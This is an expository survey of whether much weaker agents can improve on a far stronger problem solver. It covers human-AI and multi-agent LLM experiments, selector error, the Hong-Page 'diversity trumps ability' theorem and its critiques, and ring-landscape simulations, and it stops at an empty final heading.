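# Can much weaker agents add anything to a far stronger problem solver?

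## The question and the ways of measuring an answer

Research on collective problem solving studies when several agents, which may be people, computer programs or both, get better results together than one of them would alone. In some groups, one member far outperforms all the others, as a chess grandmaster does among club players, or as an AI system does in a field where it has overtaken the people who work with it. The best-known argument that such a member still has reason to use helpers, even if it beats every one of them on average, goes back to a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. The theorem compares a diverse group with a group of top performers rather than with a single top performer.

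*Ability* here means average performance when working alone on a stated set of problems. The *strong solver* is the group member with the highest ability, and a *weak agent* is a member whose ability is much lower. Because ability is an average, a weak agent may still be good at some of the problems. For example, someone who scores badly across a whole mathematics contest may still be good at its geometry problems.

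### Better than whom?

Suppose the grandmaster's team plays whatever the grandmaster suggests. The team then easily beats its average member, though the club players have contributed nothing. Psychologists who study groups call a result better than the average member's *weak synergy* and a result better than the best member's *strong synergy*, a distinction that *Decision Rules and Group Rationality* credits to the psychologist Larson. Only strong synergy can show that the weaker members improved the result, so *synergy* on its own should mean strong synergy.

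Studies of people working with AI often use an easier test called *augmentation*, which requires only that the human and AI together do better than the human alone, whether or not they beat the AI alone. When the AI is the strong solver, a person can achieve augmentation by copying its answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, combinations beat the human alone but did worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI.

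One experiment allows all these measures to be compared. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), four language models from 2025 discussed 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and then voted. Alone, GPT-5 scored 29% and the others scored 15%, 14% and 12.5%, for an average of 17.6%. The team scored 28%, about ten points above the average but no better than GPT-5 alone. At least one member had the right answer on 47.5% of the questions, a share known as the group's *coverage*. The paper's abstract reports losses of up to 41.1%, which is the team's shortfall relative to coverage ((47.5 − 28) / 47.5). Relative to GPT-5, the loss is about 3% (1 / 29).

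### A solver with 95 and a helper with 20

Suppose a strong solver gets 95 of 100 problems right and a weak agent gets 20. As a source of answers, the weak agent can help only on the five problems that the strong solver misses. How many of those it solves depends on *error correlation*, the degree to which agents go wrong on the same problems or in the same direction. If the two err independently, the weak agent has a 20% chance on each of the five and solves one on average, though about one time in three it solves none. If it succeeds only on easy problems that the strong solver also gets right, it solves none of the five. If it specialises in the kind of problem that the strong solver misses, it could solve all five.

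| Who solves the problem | Independent errors | Weak agent's successes all inside the strong solver's | Weak agent solves every miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 19 | 20 | 15 |
| Strong solver only | 76 | 75 | 80 |
| Weak agent only | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Coverage | 96 | 95 | 100 |

The weak agent's ability is 20 in every column, but its *marginal contribution*, the change in the group's result when it joins, varies. With a perfect way of picking the right answer, the marginal contribution is 1, 0 or 5, depending on the column.

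A solver's ability and its marginal contribution can differ greatly in practice too. Xu, Hutter and colleagues, in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, give an example from the 2007 competition for SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to its variables. An entrant called TTS solved 39 problems, compared with 72 for the better-known Minisat, but 12 of those 39 were problems that no other entrant solved.

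Marginal contribution has a known flaw. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues point out in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* that if a group contains two identical copies of an important member, each has a marginal contribution of zero, because removing one still leaves the other. They prefer the Shapley value, which averages a member's marginal contribution over every order in which the group could have assembled. For the pair with independent errors, the weak agent's Shapley value is 10.5, the average of the 20 it adds if it comes first and the 1 it adds if it comes second. That may be a fair way to share credit, but when a strong solver is already at work, the relevant figure is the marginal contribution of 1.

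Even the 1 is probably too high, since problems that are hard for one solver tend to be hard for others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined two small language models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B, on 128 competition mathematics problems. Their success rates on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two models would have added five percentage points if their errors were independent, but it added only 1.6. The same pattern appears in a much larger group of AI systems. In a standard test set of 500 software faults, all 175 systems that had attempted it failed to fix the same 26. If the systems failed independently, there should be hardly any faults that none of them could fix.

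### Picking the right answer

An extra solution helps only if the selector picks it. The *selector* is the person, program or rule that chooses the group's final answer from the candidates. Iyengar writes the chance of success as the chance that a correct candidate exists multiplied by the chance that the selector picks a correct candidate when there is one.

In the 95-and-20 example with independent errors, there are 76 problems that only the strong solver gets right. Let *e* be the share of them on which the selector drops the strong solver's correct answer for the weak agent's wrong one. Let *r* be the chance that it accepts the weak agent's answer on the one problem that only the weak agent solves. The pair then scores

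95 − 76*e* + *r*.

Even if *r* is 1, the pair beats the strong agent alone only if *e* is below 1/76, or about 1.3%. A selector that wrongly drops 5% of those answers lowers the pair's score to about 92, and choosing between the two agents by coin toss lowers it to 57.5. If the weak agent solves every problem the strong one misses, the formula becomes 95 − 80*e* + 5*r*. With *r* at 1, the pair then gains as long as *e* is below 6.25%, which is still a low error rate.

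*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) gives a general version of this threshold. It rates selector quality from 0 (picking at random) to 1 (always picking the best candidate). A mixed team beats its best member only if selector quality exceeds (*B* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*), where *B* is the best member's average, *M* is the average over all members and *O* is the result with perfect selection. For the pair with independent errors, the threshold is 37.5/38.5, or 0.97. A weaker helper lowers *M*, which raises the threshold towards 1. The formula uses a simple linear model and assumes that a selector gains nothing by choosing among one member's repeated attempts, which is often false.

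Automatic selectors can do better or worse than the best single solver. Xu and colleagues built two that used a problem's features to choose which of the same 18 SAT solvers to run on it. On problems from practical applications, the best single solver solved 71.7%, and at least one of the 18 solved 84.3%. The newer selector solved 75.3%, but the older one solved 70.3%, less than running the best solver every time.

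*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how quickly the benefit shrinks as a selector gets worse. The experiment drew 32 answers to each school mathematics question from a small language model. A random pick was right 20.9% of the time, and a perfect checker raised that to 77.2%, equal to coverage. Accuracy fell to 53.1% when 10% of the checker's verdicts were flipped and to 28.7% when 30% were flipped. With half flipped, it was 21.1%, about the same as picking at random.

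Voting does not solve this problem. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that extra votes only make the most common answer more certain to win, whether or not it is right. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the success rates of voting and learned scoring models levelled off before 100 attempts, well below coverage. A weak agent whose correct answer is in the minority therefore adds to coverage but does not change which answer wins. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) argues that a selector needs evidence about the answers themselves, such as the result of running a program or checking a proof. With a proof checker, *e* and the risk from the helper's one extra solution are both practically zero. No such checker exists for a business plan, so the 1.3% requirement is very hard to meet.

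### The strong solver with the same budget

Consulting a helper takes time, and the strong solver could have spent that time on the problem. The *equal-budget baseline* is the strong solver working alone with the extra time or attempts the group would have used. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, call a team result above this baseline "budgeted synergy".

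How hard the baseline is to beat depends on the way the strong solver fails. Take 95 as its average over many runs:

- If it always fails the same five problems, a second attempt gains nothing, and the weak agent's expected extra solution is pure profit.
- If it misses every problem 5% of the time by bad luck, a second attempt raises coverage to 99.75, against 96 with the weak agent.
- If it always solves 90 problems and solves each of the other ten half the time, a second attempt gives 97.5. The weak agent again gives 96.

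The rule behind these cases, which Iyengar derives, is that mixing in a second model beats making more attempts with the first only if the second does better on the problems that the first still fails. Llama-3-8B shows that both kinds of failure occur together. It solved competition problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard for it, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them, but the model solved only 61% because it almost never succeeded on 44 of the 128. A different model might solve some of these, but Gemma-7B offered little help, as both models failed on 38 of the problems at least 95% of the time.

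Many reported team gains look weaker against this baseline. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single language models and teams the same total amount of reasoning text on questions that require chaining several facts. At every budget except the smallest, the single model scored highest or statistically tied for highest. Their theoretical explanation is that messages agents compute from a shared context cannot contain more information about the answer than the context itself. This reasoning is sound for their teams, which consisted of copies of one model, but it does not cover a helper with information the strong solver lacks.

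By contrast, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that varied teams recovered more relevant information than uniform ones with equal computation. But in one of its comparisons, all the agents came from the same three models of similar size and differed only in their assigned personas, so that comparison has little bearing on a large gap in ability.

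Price can also favour weak agents in the comparison. In one of Iyengar's tests, an attempt by a large model cost about as much as eight by a small one. On a budget equal to the cost of four small-model attempts, three attempts by the small model plus checking solved 36% of the problems. That budget was too small for even one attempt by the large model.

### Finding, checking and freeing time

Besides finding solutions that the strong solver misses, a weak agent can also check solutions that others have found, or choose among them. Recognising a right answer is often easier than producing one. For example, anyone who can multiply can confirm a factorisation they could not have found. A weak agent that checked reliably could use the strong solver's repeated attempts to reach the 97.5 or 99.75 in the example above, without solving anything itself.

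A strong solver's wrong answers may be harder to catch. On one set of programming problems, Iyengar found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. A checker can also do harm. Filtering a software agent's repairs through an AI checker cut its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the checker rejected correct repairs and the agent had only one attempt at each fault.

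A weak agent may also free the strong solver's time. Suppose 200 problems are waiting, and the strong solver has time for only 100 and solves 95 of them. If the weak agent takes the other 100 and solves 20, the total is 115, even if the strong solver could have solved those 20 given more time. Coverage does not measure this gain. The gain requires a shortage of the strong solver's time, and it shrinks as the strong solver spends more time explaining the work or correcting it. The example also assumes that the weak agent's 80 wrong answers do no damage.

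How much a team helps seems to depend heavily on whether the work divides cleanly. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of language models with single models across 260 set-ups with matched computation. The teams' results ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis that splits into parts to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. There is much less evidence on people working with AI. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled gave each side its own sub-tasks in advance.

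### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether any real group meets them. In simulations, researchers can vary the gap in ability freely, though only on invented problems. Solver programs give the cleanest figures for coverage and marginal contribution, because a researcher can run every program on every problem, but the programs do not argue with or defer to one another. Groups of people do both, usually with a much smaller gap than 95 to 20. Language models allow wide gaps and exact budgets, but their similar training may make their errors more alike than those of a person and a machine. Experiments that pair people with AI come closest to the practical case. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the person made the final decision, so when the AI was stronger, the weaker party was usually the selector.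 Chess and mathematics offer some of the widest gaps on record, but researchers seldom have a matching run of the strong solver alone.

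## The Hong-Page theorem and what it proves

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) conclude that a random team from a large pool of agents can beat a team of the pool's best performers. The agents in their theorem start from some solution to a problem and improve it until they get stuck. Hong and Page summarize the result as "diversity trumps ability". By diversity they mean *functional diversity*, or differences in how agents represent a problem and search for solutions, not demographic differences such as age or ethnicity.

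Hong and Page give the example of an organisation that tests 1,000 job applicants, who score between 60% and 90%. It could hire the top scorer, the 20 people with the next-highest scores, or 20 random applicants. They say their theorem gives conditions under which the 20 random applicants are a better choice than the 20 high scorers. But their proof compares a team against the single best agent, which makes the theorem less useful for hiring and more relevant to whether weak agents can help a strong solver.

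### The assumptions

The problem is to find the best member of a finite set *X* of possible solutions. A function *V*, the problem's *landscape*, gives each solution a value between 0 and 1, and only one solution, the optimum, has the value 1. An agent is a function *f* that takes any starting solution *x* to the solution *f*(*x*) where the agent stops. The stopping point depends on the agent's *heuristic*, its rule for choosing which candidates to try next, but only the starting and stopping points matter for the theorem. A solution that an agent cannot improve is a *local optimum* for that agent. An agent's ability is the sum of *p*(*x*) × *V*(*f*(*x*)) over all solutions, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of starting at *x* and is above zero for every solution.

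Hong and Page make six assumptions about the agents in the pool:

- All agents use the same value function *V*.
- No agent makes a solution worse, so *V*(*f*(*x*)) is at least *V*(*x*).
- Running an agent again from its stopping point changes nothing, so *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*).
- The problem is difficult: every agent fails to reach the optimum from at least one start.
- The pool is diverse: at every solution except the optimum, at least one agent moves to a different solution.
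- One agent has higher ability than every other.

Hong and Page allow a team to work together in any way, provided that it stops only at a solution no member can improve. The simplest method is to take turns, with each member starting where the last one stopped.

The theorem concerns agents drawn at random from the pool, with replacement, where each agent has a nonzero chance of being drawn. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are two numbers, *n* and a larger *N*, such that *n* random agents do better together than the best *n* out of *N* random agents.

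*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) points out that the theorem's assumptions cannot all hold when there are only two options. The diversity assumption then requires an agent who moves from the wrong option to the right one. Such an agent always ends up with the right answer, which the difficulty assumption rules out.

### The proof

Take the random team first. Let *m* be the chance of drawing the least likely agent in the pool. At any solution short of the optimum, at least one agent can move, so the chance that a random agent is stuck there is at most 1 − *m*. The chance that all *n* members are stuck there is at most (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If |*X*| is the number of solutions, the chance that the team shares any sticking point short of the optimum is at most

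(|*X*| − 1) × (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

For four solutions and three equally likely agents, this bound is about 5% for a team of ten and below 0.1% for a team of twenty. The bounds for all team sizes add up to a finite number, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma from probability theory implies that a team that keeps growing will eventually have no shared sticking point except the optimum.

For the top performers, Hong and Page use the law of large numbers. As the number of draws *N* grows, the best agent eventually comes up at least *n* times. The best *n* of the *N* agents are then all copies of it. Since running an agent again from its stopping point changes nothing, the copies do exactly as well as the best agent alone. By the difficulty assumption, that agent sometimes fails, so a large enough random team beats it.

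Hong and Page describe the identical copies as a by-product of assuming a finite number of solutions. They say that in a more general version, the top performers are merely similar. Romaniega (2023) replies in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that the general version relies on a further assumption that places the best agents close to one another. Both versions therefore assume, rather than prove, that the best performers think alike.

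Romaniega also restates the theorem without random draws or copies. Under the same assumptions, the whole pool working together does better than its best member alone. The original theorem compares two teams, but it amounts to nearly the same thing, because a random team large enough for the proof will almost certainly include the best agent.

### Four solutions and three solvers

Romaniega illustrates the assumptions with four solutions, *a* to *d*, and three solvers.

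| Start | Value | Solver 1 stops at | Solver 2 stops at | Solver 3 stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.25 | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | 0.50 | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | 0.75 | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* | 1.00 | *d* | *d* | *d* |
| Average value reached | | 0.75 | 0.6875 | 0.6875 |

With all four starts equally likely, solver 1 has the highest ability. The only point below the optimum where it gets stuck is *b*, and solver 2 can move from *b* to *c*. If the two start at *a*, solver 1 moves to *b*, solver 2 moves on to *c*, and solver 1 finishes at *d*. The pair reaches *d* from every start, so its average is 1. Solver 3 has the same ability as solver 2, but like solver 1 it gets stuck at *b*, so adding it to solver 1 leaves the average at 0.75.

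Solver 2 is a very limited helper. An agent that did nothing would average 0.625, the average value of a random start, and solver 2 improves on that only by moving from *b* to *c*.

The two weaker solvers can beat solver 1 without its help. From *a*, solver 3 moves to *b* and solver 2 moves on to *c*, where both are stuck. They end at *c* from three of the four starts and average 0.8125, compared with solver 1's 0.75. Romaniega's claim that a group without solver 1 cannot outperform it is therefore wrong by the theorem's own measure of performance.

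### When a weak agent helps

The same reasoning works for any strong solver and any weak agent. Let the strong solver work first and hand over only when it is stuck. Write *q*(*s*) for the chance that it stops at solution *s*, and *g*(*s*) for the solution that the pair finally reaches from there. The gain from adding the weak agent is the sum, over all solutions *s*, of

*q*(*s*) × [*V*(*g*(*s*)) − *V*(*s*)].

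A term is zero unless the weak agent can move the pair off *s*, so the weak agent helps only if it can improve at least one solution where the strong solver gets stuck. One such solution is enough, because every solution has some chance of being the start. Romaniega's short proof of the theorem needs only the best agent and one other agent who can improve a solution where the best agent fails.

The formula doesn't include the weak agent's ability or the gap between the two agents. For example, a problem might have a hundred solutions, worth 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, each equally likely to be the starting point. A strong solver reaches the optimum from every solution except the one worth 0.50, where it gets stuck, so it averages 0.995. A helper whose only move is from that solution to the optimum averages 0.51, barely better than the 0.505 of a random pick, but together they always reach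 the optimum. Another helper might reach the optimum from every solution except those worth 0.50 and 0.51. It averages 0.99 but adds nothing, because it also gets stuck at 0.50.

As with the 95-and-20 pair, the strong solver's own failures limit the gain, here to 0.005.

The order in which the agents work also matters. Suppose a search is equally likely to start from any of three solutions, worth 0.2, 0.5 and 1. From the worst one, the strong solver reaches the optimum, but the weak agent gets only as far as the middle one, where both are stuck. If the weak agent goes first, the pair averages 0.67, compared with 0.83 for the strong solver alone, even though neither agent ever makes a solution worse. Hong and Page acknowledge that how a team works together affects its results. Their proof avoids this problem because a large enough random team can improve on any solution short of the optimum,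 whatever order its members work in.

### Thompson's objections and the replies

The theorem's best-known critic is the mathematician Abigail Thompson. Her first objection in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) is that the theorem is false as published. The diversity assumption requires only that some agent move away from each solution short of the optimum, even if the move is to an equally good solution. In her counterexample, *b* and *c* have the same value and *d* is the optimum. One agent moves from *b* to *c*, another moves from *c* to *b*, and the best agent is stuck at both. A team that starts at *b* or *c* never reaches *d*, even though some agent can always move. To rule this out, Thompson adds the assumption that no two solutions have the same value.

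Page replied in a 2015 letter that her counterexample violates a condition in his book *The Difference*. The letter gives the condition as requiring that some of the problem solvers be able to find a solution of higher value. Romaniega objects that the book's wording is weaker, requiring only that for every solution short of the optimum, there are some solvers for whom it is not a local optimum. But Hong and Page's 2004 paper gives Page some support, because it describes a local optimum as a solution from which the agent finds nothing of higher value. By that definition, *b* and *c* are local optima for everyone, so the counterexample does violate the book's condition. The theorem's formal assumption is still too weak, but it is easy to repair.

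Daniel Kuehn, replying to Thompson in 2017, suggested a tie-breaking rule, noting that shoppers who like apples and oranges equally still make it to the cashier. Romaniega responds that a tie-breaking rule can choose *b* or *c* but can never get the team to *d*. Each has a point. If the rule ranks *c* above *b*, the agent who moves from *c* to *b* makes things worse, so the example no longer meets the theorem's assumptions and doesn't refute it, but the team is still stuck at *c*.

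A more serious charge is that the corrected theorem is trivial. Hong and Page assume that the best agent sometimes fails, and their other assumptions guarantee that the whole pool never does, so it follows immediately that the pool beats the best agent. Romaniega agrees with Thompson, and adds that the probability theory only ensures that the right agents turn up in each team. The charge seems correct, but an easy result can still correct a mistaken belief. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson gives the example of a track coach, who should obviously pick the fastest runners for a relay team. On his reading, Hong and Page have shown that "pick the best individuals" is not a conceptual truth, because it fails in at least one model of group problem solving.

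Thompson also objects to the theorem's use of copies and its team sizes. She writes that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, which ten people are unlikely to do. To show what the theorem requires, she assigns each of six agents to one face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six agents. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include the best agent at least fifty times, so the top fifty are all copies of it. The theorem then amounts to saying that fifty problem solvers chosen from six will beat the best fifty of 10,000 chosen from the same six, which makes no sense as hiring advice.

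A random team has to be large because it includes the necessary agents only by chance. For a pool of twelve agents, Romaniega estimates that a team needs about 17 members on average to include the best agent and one who complements it, and about 36 to include all twelve. The theorem therefore gives no information about hiring 20 of 1,000 applicants. It also doesn't explain the computer experiment in the same paper, because the experiment's landscapes very likely contain points where every agent is stuck, as Thompson notes.

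### What happens when the assumptions change

Romaniega gives further cases in which a small change to the assumptions removes the result. In one, there is no unique best agent. This can happen even when all starts are equally likely and no two solutions have the same value, although Hong and Page state that it cannot. Suppose solutions *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are worth 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 1. One agent is stuck at *a* and *b* but moves from *c* to *d*. Another moves from *a* and *b* to *c* and is stuck there. Both average 0.7, and together they always reach *d*, so no random team can beat the top two. Exact ties are rare, and Hong and Page ultimately claim only that uniqueness holds "generically". But measurements of ability are uncertain, so in practice it may be impossible to tell which of several top agents is best.

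The result can also fail if each agent may join a team only once. In the example with three solvers, the possible pairs average 1, 0.8125 and 0.75, so a random pair averages 0.854. The top pair is solver 1 with either of the other two, who tie for second place. If a coin toss settles the tie, the top pair averages 0.875, which is better than the random pair.

The theorem also assumes that copies of an agent add nothing. Hong and Page set *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), so the strong solver gains nothing from a second attempt, which is wrong for a solver that fails partly by chance. Romaniega argues that a capable agent would normally produce a better answer with more time, and that several copies of Einstein would divide the work between them. If copies can improve on each other's solutions, a diverse team may have nothing left to add. Comparing the team with such copies is another form of the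 equal-budget baseline.

Romaniega also proves a theorem of his own, "ability trumps diversity". Agents now take turns in random order, and the team stops in disagreement if one agent reverses another's move. In the ability group, nobody ever makes a solution worse, and at least one member can improve any solution short of the optimum. Its members are otherwise much alike. They all know the answer from certain starts, and from each of the other starts only one of them suggests a different solution. The diversity group has a far wider range of moves, but one of its members makes one particular solution worse. The ability group always reaches the optimum, while the diversity group sometimes ends in disagreement and so averages less than 1.

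This comparison also favors one side, in this case the ability group. Someone in that group can always improve the current solution, which is the property the original proof relied on. The diversity group loses partly because a disagreement ends the search. If its members could compare the two disputed solutions and keep the better one, and someone could then improve that solution, the bad move would do no harm. Romaniega does not assume that someone could improve it. He also doesn't specify the size of the loss, which could be tiny. He claims no social relevance for the theorem and uses it to show how easily a change of assumptions reverses the conclusion.

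Other authors have studied the same question with different models. Geller and Misiurewicz, in *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023), consider the teams of near-copies to be the main deficiency of the original model. In their model, an agent has a certain chance of making progress with each of several skills, and only some skills are useful for a given problem. Suppose that just one of 20 skills works on the problem, and that two agents each have two skills, with a success rate of one half for each skill. The pair succeeds 7.5% of the time on average if both agents have the same two skills, and 10% of the time if they have four different skills between them. Greater ability also raises the pair's chances. Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, derives an exact threshold at which greater diversity outweighs greater competence in a vote.

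In Geller and Misiurewicz's model, any agent with some chance of success adds something wherever the strong solver might fail. This is because the model assumes that their failures are independent, which is often untrue, so it tends to overstate how much weak agents help.

### One far stronger solver

Several of these objections no longer apply when the question is whether weak agents can help one far stronger solver. The solver is already in the group, so the argument needs no copies and no enormous random team. It is also the unique best agent, because it is far stronger than the others. The condition about sticking points remains, and the most recent defence of the theorem rests on a similar idea. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem does not literally apply in realistic cases and that "Diversity doesn't really trump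 ability", but argues that it contains a useful mechanism, which he calls "baton-passing". Solver 2 taking over from solver 1 at *b* is a simple case. Barrett, who is writing about democracy, thinks the mechanism works in more situations than the theorem covers, including bargaining between people who do not share values, and that it helps explain how solutions improve over time.

The theorem does not establish whether a much weaker agent can ever make progress where a far stronger one is stuck. Hong and Page cite earlier work in which diverse groups tended to outperform their best member, provided that the other members were nearly as good. Their own theorem replaces that condition with the diversity assumption, which says that wherever the best agent is stuck, some agent in the pool can find an improvement. This is the most doubtful assumption when the gap is 95 to 20. A club chess player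 may have nothing to add in the positions that defeat a grandmaster, and no theorem can settle whether that is so. Even when the assumption holds for a pool, most of its weak agents may add nothing, just as solver 3 adds nothing to solver 1 alone or to solvers 1 and 2 together.

The assumption that nobody makes a solution worse is also harder for weak agents to meet than it looks. Page's popular account replaces it with the condition that each solver's local optima "can be written down in a list", which he takes to mean that all the solvers are smart. Romaniega points out that an agent who turned every solution into the worst possible one would meet that condition. The formal theorem's assumption excludes such agents, and it also gives the team a perfect selector, since no change is ever for the worse.

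*The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* criticises political uses of the theorem for relying on an "oracle assumption" of this kind, which makes political problems look simpler than they are. The assumption is reasonable where a reliable test exists, such as timing two versions of a program to see which is faster. Without such a test, adding a weak agent that can improve on a few of the strong solver's sticking points no longer guarantees a better overall result.

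## Simulations of diverse groups and able groups

The theorem applies only to teams large enough to include every agent that matters, so the evidence for teams of ordinary size comes from a computer experiment that Hong and Page published in the same paper. In it, ten random agents did better together than the ten best. Other researchers have since rerun the experiment, changed its landscape and disagreed about what causes the result. But all the agents in the original experiment were nearly equal in ability.

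### Ten agents on a ring

The landscape is a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. An agent has three different jump lengths between 1 and 12, which it tries in a fixed order. Suppose an agent with the jumps 1, 4 and 11 starts at point 100. It looks at point 101 and moves there if the value is higher. If not, it stays at point 100 and looks at point 104. If 104 is better, it moves there, looks at 115 next, and then returns to its first jump. It stops when none of its three jumps leads to a higher value. Since the order of the jumps matters, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible agents. An agent's ability is the average of the values where it stops, taken over all 2,000 starting points.

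Hong and Page compared teams of the best agents on each landscape with teams of agents drawn at random, and averaged the results over 50 trials. Each team searched by relay, with members taking turns until none could improve the result.

| Team size | Longest jump | Random team | Team of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 94.53 | 92.56 |
| 20 | 12 | 94.72 | 93.78 |
| 10 | 20 | 96.08 | 93.52 |

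Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the experiment with teams of nine on 1,000 landscapes. Random teams averaged 94.82 and teams of the best agents averaged 92.53. The margin is only about two points, but the random team won on 97.6% of the landscapes, so the result is reliable.

Hong and Page give individual scores for one run. The best of the 1,320 agents averaged 87.3 and the worst 84.3. A point picked at random is worth 50 on average, so even the worst agent achieved 92% of the best agent's improvement on chance. Ten random agents together reached 94.7 in that run, 7.4 points more than the best agent alone. This is a clear case of synergy, but the agents were nearly equal in ability, so the experiment did not test what an agent that scores 20 can do for one that scores 95.

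A weaker agent with one jump instead of three would keep moving only while the next point on the ring was higher. Its average would be 100 × (*e* − 2), or about 72, where *e* is the base of natural logarithms. Suppose it joins the agent that averages 87.3, and its jump is one the stronger agent lacks. Wherever the stronger agent gets stuck, the helper checks one more point, which is higher about 12.7% of the time. When that point is higher, the average gain is half the distance to 100. The helper would therefore add at least 0.8 points on average.

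The helper's low ability hardly matters in this calculation, because on a random ring every unchecked point is equally promising, whichever agent checks it. A club player's suggestions are less likely to help a grandmaster, because most of the moves the grandmaster has not considered are bad.

### Randomness or a wider range of jumps

Hong and Page attribute the random team's success to its diversity. They measure how different two agents are by comparing their jumps position by position. Random teams of ten averaged 91% on this measure, and teams of the best agents averaged 71%.

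Thompson reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. She argued that if diversity were the cause, teams with the highest possible diversity rating should do even better. She built several such teams, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She also objected to the label "diversity", writing that one could just as well call the rating "hostility" and conclude that hostility trumps ability.

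Her test exposed a flaw in the rating. Under Hong and Page's measure, an agent with the jumps (5, 6, 9) is completely different from one with (9, 5, 6), although both get stuck at the same points. If jumps can be up to 20 long, a team of ten can get the maximum rating with only ten different jumps among its members, while ten random agents have about 16 different jumps on average.

The philosopher Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, proposed a better measure, the share of all available jumps that a team's members have between them. According to *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, a conference draft by Landemore and Sakai (2024), Singer found that this measure explains the success of random teams much better than the original rating. Grim and colleagues also built teams that repeated as few jumps as possible, and these significantly outperformed random teams. This answers Thompson's claim about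 randomness, because drawing agents at random is just an easy way to get a wide range of jumps.

Teams of the best agents have a much narrower range of jumps. On one of the landscapes that Grim and colleagues list, the nine best agents had only five different jumps between them (2, 4, 5, 6 and 12), whereas nine random agents would have about eleven. The range matters because a team stops only at a point that none of its jumps can improve. A point higher than five random others is worth 85.7 on average, and one higher than twelve others is worth 92.9. Teams score better than this, partly because searches end at high points more often than at low ones.

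### An agent that checks everything

If the range of jumps explains the result, a random team may win simply by trying every jump. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) report in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* that nearly half of the random teams of ten had all twelve jumps, and only about 13% lacked two or more. A team with all twelve checks every point within reach before it stops, so a team with fewer jumps has little chance of beating it, however well those jumps suit the landscape.

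A single agent with all twelve jumps would get stuck at the same points as the complete team. The model contains no such agent, because it gives every agent three jumps. Thompson raises a more extreme case. She points out that the best algorithm for the ring checks all 2,000 points and picks the highest. An agent using it would always find the optimum, so the others would have nothing to add.

Hong and Page assume that every agent sometimes fails, which is reasonable for problems with far too many possible solutions to check. The limit of three jumps is harder to defend when the gap in ability is large. On the ring, one agent is better than another only because its three jumps happen to suit the landscape. Real experts are usually better partly because they know more methods, often including most of the ones a beginner knows. If the strong solver has all of the weak agent's jumps, the weak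 agent can't improve on any solution where the strong solver gets stuck, so it adds nothing. On the ring, this happens only when both agents have the same three jumps, which is true of about one random pair in 220. The model therefore almost guarantees that a helper brings something new, but whether weak agents do is the question in dispute.

### Smoother landscapes

The best agents on a random ring are best only by luck. Grim and colleagues found that among the nine best agents on each of 100 landscapes, every jump was about equally common, so success on one landscape does not predict success on the next. They argue that an expert should do well on new problems of the same kind, so the original experiment did not test expertise.

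To give skill a role, they made the landscapes smoother. They drew random values only at intervals, rather than at every point, and joined them with straight lines. The *smoothing factor* is roughly the average interval. On a smoothed ring, neighbouring points have similar values, so an agent can climb a slope step by step.

With jumps of up to 12, random teams won only when the smoothing factor was below 4. Above that, teams of the best agents won, but only slightly. At a factor of 6, the best agents' teams averaged 0.760 on a scale from 0 to 1, and random teams averaged 0.756. Skill began to carry over from one landscape to another. At a factor of 6, more than 99% of the best agents had a jump of 1, and nearly all had a jump of 12. The short jump lets an agent follow a slope to its top, and the long one can take it across a valley.

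Random teams regained their advantage when agents had a larger choice of jumps. At a smoothing factor of 8, they won again once jumps could be up to 24 long. As a rough rule, random teams win when the longest possible jump is at least three times the smoothing factor. Grim and colleagues think the range of jumps is again part of the reason, since random agents repeat one another less when they have more jumps to choose from.

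How the team works together also matters. In a *tournament*, all members search from the same point, and the best result becomes everyone's next starting point. Hong and Page had reported that their findings did not seem to depend on whether teams used relays or tournaments. On smoother landscapes, however, Grim and colleagues found that random teams performed much better relative to teams of the best agents in tournaments than in relays. They also found that the random teams' relative performance improved as team size increased.

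### Stairways and yes-or-no decisions

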